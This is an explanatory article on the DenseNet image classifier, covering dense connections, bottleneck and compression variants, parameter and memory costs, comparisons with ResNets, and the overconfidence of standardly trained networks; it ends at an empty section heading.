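# DenseNet: how the densely connected convolutional network works, and what its calibration shows about standard training

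## What should a reader know first about image classifiers and their confidence?

DenseNet is a neural network that sorts images into classes. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* as a variation on the convolutional networks of the time. Each layer in a DenseNet reads the outputs of all earlier layers in its group, whereas an ordinary layer reads only the output of the layer just before it. DenseNet has since become a common test case for studying confidence, the probability that a classifier attaches to its answer. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a DenseNet classifies about 94 to 96 per cent of the test images correctly, but its average confidence is higher than its accuracy.

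An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. For the CIFAR-10 dataset, the list has ten labels: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. According to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the dataset has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, 1,024 for each of red, green and blue. The test set has exactly 1,000 images of each class, so random guessing gets about 10 per cent right. The classes do not overlap, since "automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and pickups appear in neither.

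The UCI Machine Learning Repository dates CIFAR-10 to 2009, when researchers at the University of Toronto drew it from a larger collection called Tiny Images and gave it more reliable labels. They intended it for evaluating generative models, which produce images, but other researchers widely adopted it as a classification benchmark. An early convolutional network that Krizhevsky lists as a baseline misclassified 18 per cent of the test images, or 11 per cent with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images.

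### From pixels to feature maps

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the number underneath and adds up the products. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example with a 3 by 3 input whose rows are 0 1 2, 3 4 5 and 6 7 8, and a 2 by 2 filter whose rows are 0 1 and 2 3. In the upper left corner, the result is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19, and the other three positions give 25, 37 and 43. These four numbers form the filter's output grid, called a feature map. A filter with the weights 1 and −1 side by side can detect vertical edges, because the result is zero where neighbouring pixels match and non-zero at a vertical edge. Modern networks learn their filter weights during training instead of using filters designed by hand.

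*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) attributes the efficiency of convolution to computing each output from only a small patch of the input and using the same filter at every position. A 3 by 3 filter for colour images therefore needs only 27 weights, nine per colour, however large the image. The three colours are the input's channels. A layer with 16 filters produces 16 feature maps, which become the next layer's input channels. A border of zeros around the input keeps each feature map as large as the image. With each added layer, an output depends on a wider region of the image. After two 3 by 3 convolutions, it depends on a 5 by 5 patch of pixels.

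Convolutional networks put a few other operations between the convolutions. ReLU, or rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number with zero (ReLU(x) = max(x, 0)). Without a non-linear step like this, a stack of convolutions would amount to a single linear operation. Pooling shrinks the feature maps. *A Survey on State-of-the-art Deep Learning Applications and Challenges* (2024) describes a form that replaces each 2 by 2 window with its maximum or average, so a 32 by 32 map becomes 16 by 16.

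Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network. During training, it takes each feature map's values across a small batch of images, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, which gives them a mean of zero and a variance of one. It then multiplies by one learned number and adds another, so that the network can undo the rescaling where that helps. After training, fixed averages replace the batch statistics, so the output for one image no longer depends on the others in the batch. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, used this method to match the accuracy of a leading image classifier in 14 times fewer training steps.

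The reason batch normalisation works is still not fully settled. Ioffe and Szegedy credited it with steadying the distribution of inputs each layer receives as earlier layers change. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) found no link between that effect and the gain in performance, and proposed instead that normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, which makes training steps more dependable.

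### From feature maps to probabilities

The last layer of the network turns the feature maps into one raw score per class. These scores, the logits, can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all of them, so that

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

where z_i is the logit of class i and K is the number of classes. The class with the largest logit gets the largest probability, and that class is the network's prediction.

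Cross-entropy loss measures how well the probabilities fit the true label. For one image, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, and for a set of images it is the average. Statisticians call this the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the arithmetic is as follows.

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Loss if this class is correct |
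|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | 0.17 |
| dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | 2.17 |
| ship | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | 3.17 |

The prediction is "cat", with a probability of 84 per cent. Doubling all three logits, from 3, 1 and 0 to 6, 2 and 0, leaves the prediction the same but raises its probability to 98 per cent. The loss falls from 0.17 to 0.02 if the image shows a cat, but rises from 2.17 to 4.02 if it shows a dog. The scale of the logits therefore affects the loss a good deal without changing the predicted class.

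The loss also never reaches zero. As *Dive into Deep Learning* points out, that would take a probability of exactly one for the correct class, which no finite logits can produce. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit is that class's probability minus one. For any other class, the derivative is the class's probability. For the cat in the table, the derivative is 0.844 − 1 = −0.156, so raising the cat's logit would still lower the loss even though the prediction is already right.

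### Training and testing

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower the average loss on the training images. Stochastic gradient descent uses one small random batch of images at a time. For each batch, it computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change as each weight changes, and moves each weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the length of the step. An epoch is one pass through all the training images. Huang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 300 epochs on batches of 64 images, or roughly 234,000 steps. They started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten halfway through training and again at three quarters.

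They also used weight decay, which adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This penalty shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, which discourages large weights. With their setting of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, it shrinks each weight by one part in 100,000 per step. For DenseNet and its relatives, standard training means using stochastic gradient descent with weight decay to lower the cross-entropy loss until the network fits the training images almost perfectly.

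A large network can fit even randomly assigned labels, so an almost perfect fit to the training images proves little about how it will perform on new ones. Researchers therefore measure its error on separate test images. The difference between the test error and the training error is called the generalisation gap. For deep networks, it is often large compared with the training error, which may be close to zero. Researchers also need data for choosing settings such as the learning rate. If they used the test images, they could choose settings that suit those particular images and have no way of noticing, so they set aside part of the training data as a validation set. Huang and colleagues held out 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation, then trained the final networks on all 50,000 and reported the test error.

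### Why depth was a problem

More layers let a network build more complex features, and deeper networks did better, but only up to a point. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain convolutional networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, and the deeper one had higher error on both the training and test images. A plain network of 110 layers misclassified more than 60 per cent of images.

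Overfitting cannot explain this, since an overfitted network does well on its training data. The deeper networks also had enough capacity to match the shallower ones. If 36 layers that each pass their input on unchanged are added to a trained 20-layer network, the resulting 56-layer network has exactly the same error. So a solution at least that good exists, but gradient descent failed to find it.

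A common explanation for why very deep plain networks train poorly is that gradients shrink towards zero or blow up as they pass back through many layers, and *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) still gives it. Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients an unlikely cause in their own experiments, because their plain networks used batch normalisation and the gradients they checked were healthy in size. Training for three times as long did not fix the problem either. They suspected that very deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, and left the reason open. Since they measured the gradients in the networks that failed, their account deserves more weight for those networks than the general explanation.

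Their remedy was the residual connection, a shortcut that adds a layer's input to its output. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, with x_l for the output of layer l and H_l for the operations inside that layer,

x_l = H_l(x_(l-1)) + x_(l-1)

A plain layer has only the first term. With the second term added, the layer has to learn only the change to its input, called the residual. If the input should stay the same, the layer only has to bring H_l to zero, which is easier than reproducing the input through convolutions and ReLUs. The addition also gives the gradient a direct path back to earlier layers and requires no extra weights.

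He and colleagues could therefore compare plain and residual networks with the same depth, width and number of weights. With the shortcuts, adding layers improved accuracy again. Test error on CIFAR-10 fell from 8.75 per cent at 20 layers to 6.97 at 56 and 6.43 at 110, though the 110-layer figure was the best of five runs that averaged 6.61. A network of 1,202 layers had a training error below 0.1 per cent but a test error of 7.93 per cent, which He and colleagues attributed to overfitting. Residual connections have since become a standard component of deep networks. DenseNet also has short paths between distant layers, but it joins feature maps side by side instead of adding them.

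### Confidence and calibration

All the figures so far concern accuracy, the share of a set of images that a classifier gets right. Confidence is the probability that the network gives to the class it predicts for a single image, such as 84 per cent for the cat in the table.

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which a calibrated classifier should get about 80 right. The same must hold at every other level of confidence. A classifier is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, for example when it averages 99 per cent confidence but gets 95 per cent of its predictions right.

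A classifier can be well calibrated without being accurate. A program that gave each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability of 10 per cent, whatever the image, would be right one time in ten, so it would be perfectly calibrated but useless. A classifier can also be accurate but poorly calibrated, which is more troublesome because people tend to trust an accurate classifier. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network of an early design with a 110-layer residual network. The 5-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The residual network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy.

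A network's confidence needs to be accurate when it determines who makes a decision. Guo and colleagues give the example of a disease-detection network that passes a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Suppose a hospital lets the network decide alone whenever its confidence is at least 95 per cent, expecting no more than about 5 in 100 of those decisions to be wrong. If the network is overconfident, 15 in 100 might be wrong, and no doctor would check them. The hospital could make this mistake even if it knew the network's overall error rate exactly, because its rule relies on the network's confidence in each case.

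Overconfidence is a surprising result of training with cross-entropy loss. Guo and colleagues cite a standard result that this loss, averaged over every image the classifier might be given, is lowest only when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. A network that reached that minimum would be calibrated. Training a DenseNet lowers the same loss on 50,000 images, but the trained network is overconfident on test images. The overconfidence could come from the way a DenseNet connects its layers or from the standard training it shares with most other image classifiers.

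## How does a DenseNet turn an image into class probabilities?

Like other image classifiers, a DenseNet takes pixel values as input and ends with logits and a softmax. It differs in between, where it builds up a stack of feature maps. Each layer takes the whole stack as input, computes a few new maps and adds them to the stack without changing the existing ones. At two or three points along the way, the network mixes the maps and halves their height and width.

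### The dense connection

Huang and colleagues write the rule for layer l as

x_l = H_l([x_0, x_1, …, x_(l-1)])

Here x_0 is the set of feature maps that enters a group of layers, x_1 is the set that the first layer produces, and so on. H_l stands for the operations inside layer l. The square brackets mean concatenation, which places the sets side by side as the channels of one larger input. For the first three layers, the rule gives

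x_1 = H_1(x_0)
x_2 = H_2([x_0, x_1])
x_3 = H_3([x_0, x_1, x_2])

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the two must have the same number of maps. Concatenation only requires the maps to have the same height and width, so 12 maps can be joined to 16 to give 28.

Each layer adds the same number of new maps, k, which Huang and colleagues call the growth rate. If k_0 maps enter the group, layer l reads

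k_0 + k(l − 1)

maps. With k_0 = 16 and k = 12, the first layer reads 16 maps, the second 28, the third 40 and the twelfth 148, but each of them produces only 12. The original paper defines k_0 as the number of channels in the input image. That would be three for a colour photograph, which does not fit the networks in the paper, because an ordinary convolution comes before the first group. A longer journal version by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2020), *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity*, corrects the definition to the number of channels that enter the group.

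The growth rate can be small. In the 2020 article, Huang and colleagues tried growth rates (k) from 8 to 40 on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and even the networks with k = 8 trained well. To reach an error of 24 per cent, a network with k = 24 needed about 5 billion arithmetic operations per image, while a similar one with k = 40 needed 8.8 billion. Larger growth rates looked more promising in deeper networks, so Huang and colleagues recommend choosing depth and growth rate together.

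### Inside a layer

In the basic DenseNet, H_l applies batch normalisation, then ReLU, then a 3 by 3 convolution. Most earlier networks put the convolution first. The order matters more in a DenseNet because many layers take the same feature map as input.

The map that the first of 12 layers produces is an input to all 11 later layers. Each of these applies its own batch normalisation, with its own learned scale and shift, and then ReLU before its convolution. One layer can shift the map so far down that ReLU leaves only the strongest responses, while another keeps nearly all of them. If normalisation and ReLU came after the convolution, the first layer would produce a single normalised version of the map for all 11 later layers. When Huang and colleagues compared the two orders in 2020, normalising first gave clearly lower error for the same number of parameters (the numbers that a network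 learns in training) and for the same amount of computation.

They attribute the advantage to the separate scales, which let each layer give an earlier map more or less weight. The scales can't be the whole explanation, since each layer's convolution already has its own weights for every map it reads. The separate shifts probably matter more, because they change which values ReLU sets to zero, and the convolution after ReLU can't recover those values.

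The convolution then computes the k new maps. Each new map has its own filter, with nine weights for every input map. A layer that reads m maps and produces k = 12 new ones therefore has 12 × 9 × m = 108m convolution weights. The usual border of zeros around the input keeps the new maps the same height and width as the input maps, so they can be stacked together.

The maps in one stack depend on image patches of very different sizes. If a single 3 by 3 convolution produced x_0, each number in x_0 depends on a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, while each number in x_12 can depend on 27 by 27. A late layer in the group takes all of these maps as input at once, including the fine detail in x_0 that an ordinary network would have processed 11 times by then.

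### Dense blocks and transition layers

A classifier also needs to shrink its feature maps, both to save computation and so that later filters cover more of the image. Maps of different sizes cannot go into one stack, so Huang and colleagues divide the network into dense blocks, groups of layers whose maps all have the same size, and put transition layers between blocks.

A transition layer applies batch normalisation, a 1 by 1 convolution and 2 by 2 average pooling. The 1 by 1 convolution computes each output number as a weighted sum of the values in all the input maps at one position, so it mixes channels without mixing neighbouring pixels. The pooling then halves the height and width. Common implementations, such as PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.densenet*, also put a ReLU before the convolution.

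The output of the transition layer becomes the x_0 of the next block. Layers in the second block therefore receive the first block's maps only after the transition layer has combined and shrunk them.

DenseNet connects each layer to every other layer only within a block. The abstract of the original paper describes the whole network this way and says that a network with L layers has L(L+1)/2 direct connections, but this formula also holds only within a block. In a block of 12 layers, the first layer receives one set of inputs, the second receives two and the twelfth receives twelve, which makes 78 connections. For a whole network of 40 layers, the formula would give 820. A 40-layer DenseNet with three blocks of 12 layers has 274 connections, of which 234 (3 × 78) are inside the blocks and 40 are inputs to the first convolution, two transition layers and classifier.

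In 2020, Huang and colleagues tested a network that connects every layer to every other, across all blocks. It pools the feature maps of earlier blocks down to match the size of later ones and passes them on without the 1 by 1 convolution. It performed worse than the standard design, both with the same number of parameters and with the same amount of computation. They suggest that the convolution in the transition layers helps by condensing maps that carry much the same information.

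### DenseNet-40 from start to finish

DenseNet-40 with k = 12 is the smallest network in the original paper's CIFAR-10 results that uses neither bottleneck layers nor compression, the two later refinements. It has three dense blocks of 12 layers each.

Before an image enters the network, the program takes each colour value, subtracts that colour's average over the dataset, and divides by that colour's standard deviation. *densenet-pytorch* (Veit, 2017), an implementation for the CIFAR datasets, uses an average of 125.3 and a standard deviation of 63.0 for red, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A red value of 188.3 becomes 1, and 125.3 becomes 0.

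The first convolution turns the three colour channels into 16 feature maps of 32 by 32. These maps are the input x_0 to the first dense block, whose 12 layers add 12 maps each, so the stack grows to 16 + 144 = 160 maps. The first transition layer mixes them into 160 new maps and shrinks these to 16 by 16. The second block adds another 144 maps, which makes 304, and the second transition layer shrinks them to 8 by 8. The third block adds 144 more, for a total of 448.

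Since every layer in a block ends with a convolution, the newest maps have not yet gone through normalisation or ReLU. The network applies both once more to the whole stack. Global average pooling then replaces each 8 by 8 map with the mean of its 64 numbers, which discards a feature's position and keeps only its average strength. The result is a list of 448 non-negative numbers.

The classifier computes ten weighted sums of this list, one for each class. The logit of class i is

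z_i = b_i + w_(i,1) a_1 + … + w_(i,448) a_448

where a_1 to a_448 are the pooled numbers, the w are the learned weights for that class and b_i is a learned constant. Softmax turns the ten logits into ten probabilities. The scale of the classifier's weights bears directly on confidence, since doubling every w and b would double every logit.

The 40 layers are those with learned weights, excluding batch normalisation: the first convolution, 36 convolutions in the dense blocks, two in the transition layers and the final classifier. The table gives each stage's output and parameter count, including the scale and shift that batch normalisation learns for each input map.

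| Stage | Feature maps | Height and width | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 16 | 32 × 32 | 432 |
| Dense block 1 | 160 | 32 × 32 | 108,240 |
| Transition layer 1 | 160 | 16 × 16 | 25,920 |
| Dense block 2 | 304 | 16 × 16 | 298,320 |
| Transition layer 2 | 304 | 8 × 8 | 93,024 |
| Dense block 3 | 448 | 8 × 8 | 488,400 |
| Final normalisation and pooling | 448 | 1 × 1 | 896 |
| Classifier | 10 logits | – | 4,490 |
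| Total | | | 1,019,722 |

The entry for the first dense block can be worked out from the number of maps each layer takes as input. The layers take 16, 28, 40 and so on up to 148 maps, which add up to 984. Each input map needs 108 convolution weights, for a total of 106,272, and two batch normalisation parameters, for a total of 1,968. The first transition layer has 160 × 160 = 25,600 convolution weights and 320 normalisation parameters. For each of the ten classes, the classifier has 448 weights and one constant.

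The network has 1.02 million parameters in total, consistent with the 1.0 million that Huang and colleagues report. The convolutions in the dense blocks account for 878,688 of them, or 86 per cent. Later layers have many more weights because they take more feature maps as input. The first layer of the first block has 1,728 convolution weights and the last layer of the third block has 47,088, although both produce 12 maps.

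The third block has the most parameters, but the first block needs the most computation because its filters are applied at 1,024 positions in each map, rather than the 64 in the third block. Its convolutions take about 109 million multiplications per image, compared with 31 million in the third block.

Papers can report slightly different sizes for what looks like the same DenseNet-40, partly because implementations can start with different numbers of feature maps. Veit's code starts with 24 instead of 16, even for the basic version, so its stack ends at 456 maps and the network has 1.06 million parameters.

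### Bottleneck layers and compression

Late in a block, a basic layer runs a 3 by 3 convolution over hundreds of maps to produce only 12 new ones. A bottleneck layer first reduces the number of maps with a 1 by 1 convolution. Its H_l has six steps: batch normalisation, ReLU and a 1 by 1 convolution to 4k maps, followed by batch normalisation, ReLU and a 3 by 3 convolution to k maps. With k = 12, the 1 by 1 convolution produces 48 maps that are used only within the layer, and the 3 by 3 convolution produces the 12 that join the stack.

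In a bottleneck layer that reads m maps, the two convolutions have 48m + 5,184 weights. The 5,184 weights are in the 3 by 3 filters that turn 48 maps into 12, and their number doesn't depend on m. A basic layer has 108m weights, so the bottleneck saves weights only if the layer reads more than 86 maps. A layer that reads 330 maps has 21,024 weights with the bottleneck and 35,640 without it. At the start of a network, where a layer may read only 24 maps, the bottleneck doubles the number of maps, and the layer has more than twice as many weights as a basic layer.

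The transition layers can reduce the number of feature maps. If a block ends with m maps, the transition layer's 1 by 1 convolution produces θm, rounded down to a whole number, where the compression factor θ is between 0 and 1. DenseNet-40 uses θ = 1, which keeps the number of maps unchanged. Huang and colleagues otherwise use θ = 0.5, which halves it.

A DenseNet with bottleneck layers is a DenseNet-B, one with compression is a DenseNet-C, and one with both is a DenseNet-BC. Neither the bottleneck width nor the compression factor seems to need careful tuning. In 2020 tests, Huang and colleagues found no significant difference between compression factors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in larger networks, although small networks did somewhat better with stronger compression. This surprised them, because larger networks should have more redundant maps to remove. They suggest that deep networks may make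 real use of the early maps. They also tried bottlenecks of k, 2k, 4k and 8k maps, and found the widest inefficient in small networks.

Researchers often train DenseNet-BC-100 with k = 12 on CIFAR-10. Its first convolution produces 2k = 24 maps. Each of the three blocks has 16 bottleneck layers with two convolutions each, for a total of 3 × 16 × 2 = 96 convolutions. The first convolution, two transition layers and the classifier bring the depth to 100 layers. Each block adds 16 × 12 = 192 maps.

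| Stage | Maps entering | Maps leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Dense block 1 | 24 | 216 |
| Transition layer 1 | 216 | 108 |
| Dense block 2 | 108 | 300 |
| Transition layer 2 | 300 | 150 |
| Dense block 3 | 150 | 342 |

The classifier therefore takes 342 numbers as input, fewer than in DenseNet-40. Counted the same way, the network has 769,162 parameters, which Huang and colleagues round to 0.8 million. More than half of these, 423,936, are in the 1 by 1 convolutions of the bottleneck layers, and 248,832 are in the 3 by 3 convolutions.

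A basic DenseNet with the same depth and growth rate has 7.0 million parameters, about nine times as many as DenseNet-BC-100. Bottlenecks and compression explain only part of that gap. The basic network has 96 layers that add maps to the stack, while DenseNet-BC-100 has 48 because half of its convolutions only prepare the input for the other half. The basic network therefore produces twice as many new maps and ends with 1,168 maps in its stack.

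### How to read the names

Huang and colleagues identify a DenseNet by its depth L, its growth rate k and the letters BC where they apply. Shortened names often leave out one of these, which can hide large differences. The original code for the paper, Liu's *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks (DenseNets)* (2016), builds the BC version by default, and users have to switch off both refinements to get the basic network. The 2020 article covers only the BC version and drops the letters. Its 40-layer network with k = 12 has roughly 160,000 parameters, less than a sixth as many as the basic DenseNet-40. Liu also describes wide versions that save time and memory, including a 40-layer DenseNet-BC with k = 48 and 2.7 million parameters.

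The ImageNet versions are all DenseNet-BCs with four dense blocks, and their names usually give only the depth. ImageNet photographs are much larger, 224 by 224 pixels, so the network shrinks them before the first block. A 7 by 7 convolution that moves two pixels at a time produces 2k maps of 112 by 112, and a pooling step reduces these to 56 by 56. The four blocks work on maps that are 56, 28, 14 and 7 pixels wide, respectively. All four networks in the following table have k = 32. The parameter counts for the first three come from PyTorch, and the last comes from the 2020 article.

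| Network | Layers in the four blocks | Maps at the end | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 6, 12, 24, 16 | 1,024 | 8.0 million |
| DenseNet-169 | 6, 12, 32, 32 | 1,664 | 14.1 million |
| DenseNet-201 | 6, 12, 48, 32 | 1,920 | 20.0 million |
| DenseNet-264 | 6, 12, 64, 48 | 2,688 | 33 million |

A DenseNet's depth is twice the total number of layers in the table's four blocks, plus five for the first convolution, the three transition layers and the classifier. For DenseNet-121, this gives 2 × 58 + 5 = 121. For DenseNet-264, it gives 265, and the 2020 article uses both numbers for that network. Another version, DenseNet-161, has slightly fewer layers than DenseNet-169 but twice as many parameters, 28.7 million, because its growth rate is 48.

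### An earlier network with the same connections

Huang and colleagues cite a forerunner from the 1980s, cascade-correlation. Fahlman and Lebiere's *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* describes a network built one unit at a time. Each unit computes a single number from a weighted sum of its inputs, and each new unit receives all the original inputs and the outputs of all earlier units. DenseNet follows the same rule with feature maps instead of single numbers.

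Fahlman and Lebiere trained their network very differently from a DenseNet. They adjusted each new unit's input weights until its output correlated as strongly as possible with the network's remaining error. They then fixed those weights permanently, retrained the output weights and added another unit if the error was still too high. They avoided adjusting all the weights at once because they blamed this for the slow training of the time. In a DenseNet, gradient descent adjusts every layer at every step.

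Fahlman and Lebiere's main test was to tell apart two interlocking spirals made up of 194 points. Their network succeeded in all 100 runs, using 15 units on average. For comparison, they describe a 1988 network by Lang and Witbrock with three layers of five units, in which each unit received the outputs of every earlier layer. Lang and Witbrock trained all the layers together, which is closer to how DenseNet is trained. Later researchers trained similar cascades by gradient descent, but according to Huang and colleagues, that approach only worked for networks with up to a few hundred parameters.

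## What does joining feature maps gain, and what does it cost?

The main benefit of joining feature maps side by side instead of adding them is that a DenseNet needs fewer parameters than a ResNet, a network with residual connections, to reach the same accuracy. The main drawback is that training takes more memory.

Residual networks add feature maps together, which loses information. If a sum is 5, a later layer can't tell whether it came from 2 + 3 or 4 + 1. In their 2020 article, Huang and colleagues name this as a drawback of residual connections, since a sum can cancel out useful features. In a DenseNet, the 2 and the 3 stay in separate maps, and every later layer in the block has its own weights for each.

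### Fewer parameters for the same accuracy

In the original paper, Huang and colleagues compare DenseNet-BC-100 (k = 12), which has 0.8 million parameters, with a 1,001-layer ResNet, which has 10.2 million, about thirteen times as many. With data augmentation, the DenseNet has an error of 4.51 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 22.27 per cent on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.62 and 22.71 per cent for the ResNet. The CIFAR-10 gap is 11 images out of 10,000, and the DenseNet figure comes from a single run. Among the five 110-layer ResNets that He and colleagues trained, the best run beat the average by more than this gap, so the two networks are best regarded as equally accurate. The ResNet reached a lower training loss, so its extra parameters fitted the training images more closely without making it more accurate on new ones.

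The saving is usually less than thirteenfold, because very deep ResNets gain little accuracy from their last few million parameters. A 164-layer ResNet of the same type has an error of 5.46 per cent with only 1.7 million parameters. When Huang and colleagues trained a range of small networks of both kinds on CIFAR-10, DenseNet-BC needed about a third as many parameters as a ResNet of the same accuracy.

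On ImageNet, DenseNet-201, with 20 million parameters, had a validation error of 22.58 per cent, similar to that of a 101-layer ResNet with more than 40 million. DenseNets also saved computation. One that needed as much computation as a 50-layer ResNet matched the 101-layer ResNet, which needs twice as much. Huang and colleagues used publicly available ResNet training code and replaced only the network. The settings had been chosen to suit ResNets, so they probably did not favour DenseNet.

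A network with fewer parameters doesn't always need less computation. In DenseNet-BC-100, as in DenseNet-40, the first dense block has the fewest weights but does most of the computation. A designer can shift work to the later blocks, where feature maps are smaller, by giving those blocks a higher growth rate. In 2020, Huang and colleagues tried doubling the growth rate after every transition layer. The resulting networks needed more parameters for the same accuracy but used computation much more efficiently, and they recommend this design when computation is the main concern.

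### Feature reuse

Huang and colleagues mainly credit feature reuse for the saving. Suppose a layer in a plain network needs an edge that another layer detected ten layers earlier. All the layers in between have to pass it on, which uses up some of their filters. In a dense block the original map is still in the stack, so no layer has to copy or recompute it. This is why 12 new maps per layer can be enough.

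A layer can receive early maps without using them. To check whether this happens, Huang and colleagues trained a DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-10 and plotted a heat map of the average absolute weight that each layer gives to the maps of each earlier layer. They found that layers within each block spread their weight over many inputs, including maps from the block's first layers. Transition layers also spread their weight across the whole block before them. In the second and third blocks, layers consistently give the least weight to maps from the preceding transition layer, which suggests that many of those maps are redundant and would explain why DenseNet-BC can halve their number. The final classifier uses maps from the whole last block but gives more weight to the latest ones, perhaps because the network forms its most complex features late.

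The paper calls average weight a "surrogate" for how much a layer depends on its inputs, but it is a weak one. Before the convolution, each layer multiplies every map by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Halving the scale and shift for one map and doubling the filter weights on it would leave the layer's output unchanged, but the heat map would show twice the weight for that map. The averages also don't reflect how many maps each source supplies. In the second block of DenseNet-40, 160 maps come from the transition layer and 12 from each layer after it. Even if each of the 160 had only a tenth of the weight of each map from a later layer, together they would have more weight than any one layer's 12.

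Removing connections and training the network again is a better test, and Huang and colleagues did this in 2020 in three ways:

- Layers read only from the most recent layers, up to a limit of 4, 8 or 12. Error rose, and in deep networks adding more layers stopped helping.
- Odd-numbered layers read only from even-numbered ones and the reverse, which halves the number of connections. These networks were slightly less accurate for their number of parameters. They were more accurate for the amount of computation, but only up to a moderate depth.
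- Each layer read from the layers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places back. This did worse than the standard design, especially in larger networks.

So a DenseNet can lose half its connections and still perform almost as well, provided that some long ones remain. Huang and colleagues conclude that deep layers use early features. But in the networks without long connections, both training and validation error stalled. Those networks may have lacked useful early features, or gradient descent may have failed to train them properly, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

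### Deep supervision and stochastic depth

Another proposed explanation is that dense connections make the early layers easier to train. An earlier design, the deeply supervised network, attaches a classifier to every hidden layer so that each layer gets its own error signal. A DenseNet has only one classifier, but it reads every map in the last block directly. In DenseNet-40, the gradient can get from the classifier to the first layer of the first block through just two transition layers, compared with 37 layers in a plain network of the same depth. Huang and colleagues call this implicit deep supervision.

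"Densely Connected Convolutional Networks" offers implicit deep supervision as a possible explanation for DenseNet's accuracy, but reports no experiment that isolates the effect. The explanation fits the trouble that deep networks had without connections that skip layers. But residual connections also give the gradient a short path back, so implicit deep supervision explains DenseNet's advantage over plain networks better than its advantage over ResNets.

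Huang and colleagues also compare DenseNet to stochastic depth, a training method for ResNets that several of them had helped to develop. Stochastic depth skips some layers at random in each training step but uses all of them after training. When every layer between two others is skipped, those two are directly connected for that step. If each layer is skipped with a probability of one half, two layers with five others between them are directly connected in one step out of 32 on average, whereas in a dense block they are connected at every step. DenseNet was partly inspired by the finding that ResNets train well with many layers missing, which suggested that much of what their layers compute is redundant.

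Later evidence limits this analogy between dense connections and stochastic depth. In *DenseNets Reloaded*, Kim, Heo and Han (2024) added stochastic depth to a modernised DenseNet and raised its ImageNet accuracy from 81.6 to 82.8 per cent. If dense connections already supplied the benefit of stochastic depth, adding it should have done little.

### Memory

To compute gradients, a program needs the values that went into each operation, and it normally stores them from the forward pass until the backward pass. In a DenseNet this adds up quickly. Before a basic layer can apply its convolution, the program copies all the earlier maps into one continuous stretch of memory. It then makes a second copy to hold their normalised values. (ReLU overwrites that second copy, so it needs no memory of its own.)

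In the first block of DenseNet-40, the 12 layers read 984 maps between them, so the program stores 1,968 intermediate maps, although the block ends with only 160. If the block had 24 layers, it would end with 304 maps but need 7,392 intermediate ones. For a block of m layers, each of the two sets of copies contains

m k_0 + k m(m − 1)/2

maps. The second term grows with the square of the number of layers. The software that Huang and colleagues first used also stored a gradient for every intermediate map, which doubled the total.

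Joining feature maps makes one copy of them and normalising them makes another, and neither copy is easy to avoid. Pleiss, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-Efficient Implementation of DenseNets*, found that convolutions take 30 to 50 per cent longer when their input maps are scattered around memory. Normalising each map once, after the convolution that produces it, would avoid separate normalised copies, but layers could then no longer scale and shift the same map in different ways. Normalising this way raised the error of DenseNet-BC-100 from 4.51 to 5.18 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 22.27 to 24.30 per cent on CIFAR-100.

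The solution from Pleiss and colleagues works because copying and normalising take little time compared with convolution. Normalisation takes only about 5 per cent of the time of a training step. The program sets aside two blocks of memory, one for the joined maps and one for the normalised maps, and each layer overwrites the previous layer's values. The program recomputes those values as needed during the backward pass. Only the k new maps from each layer have to stay in memory, so storage for feature maps grows in proportion to depth. The number of parameters still grows with the square of depth, but parameters take up far less memory than feature maps.

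Pleiss and colleagues measured the effect of sharing memory on DenseNet-BCs with k = 12. Without sharing, a 160-layer network used about ten times as much memory as a 40-layer one. Sharing cut the 160-layer network's memory use to 22 per cent of its previous level. With 12 gigabytes of memory, the deepest network they could train went from about 160 layers to 340. Training took 15 to 20 per cent longer, depending on the software. They also trained a 264-layer network with k = 48 and 73 million parameters, which had been impractical before. Its ImageNet error was 20.26 per cent.

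The problem arises only in training, because a trained network can discard the intermediate maps as soon as it has used them. DenseNet-121 then has to store at most 256 maps of 56 by 56, the same number as a 50-layer ResNet. The 2020 article gives DenseNet-121 an advantage, with 224 maps, because it counts only half of the 64 maps that enter the first block.

### Why ResNets prevailed

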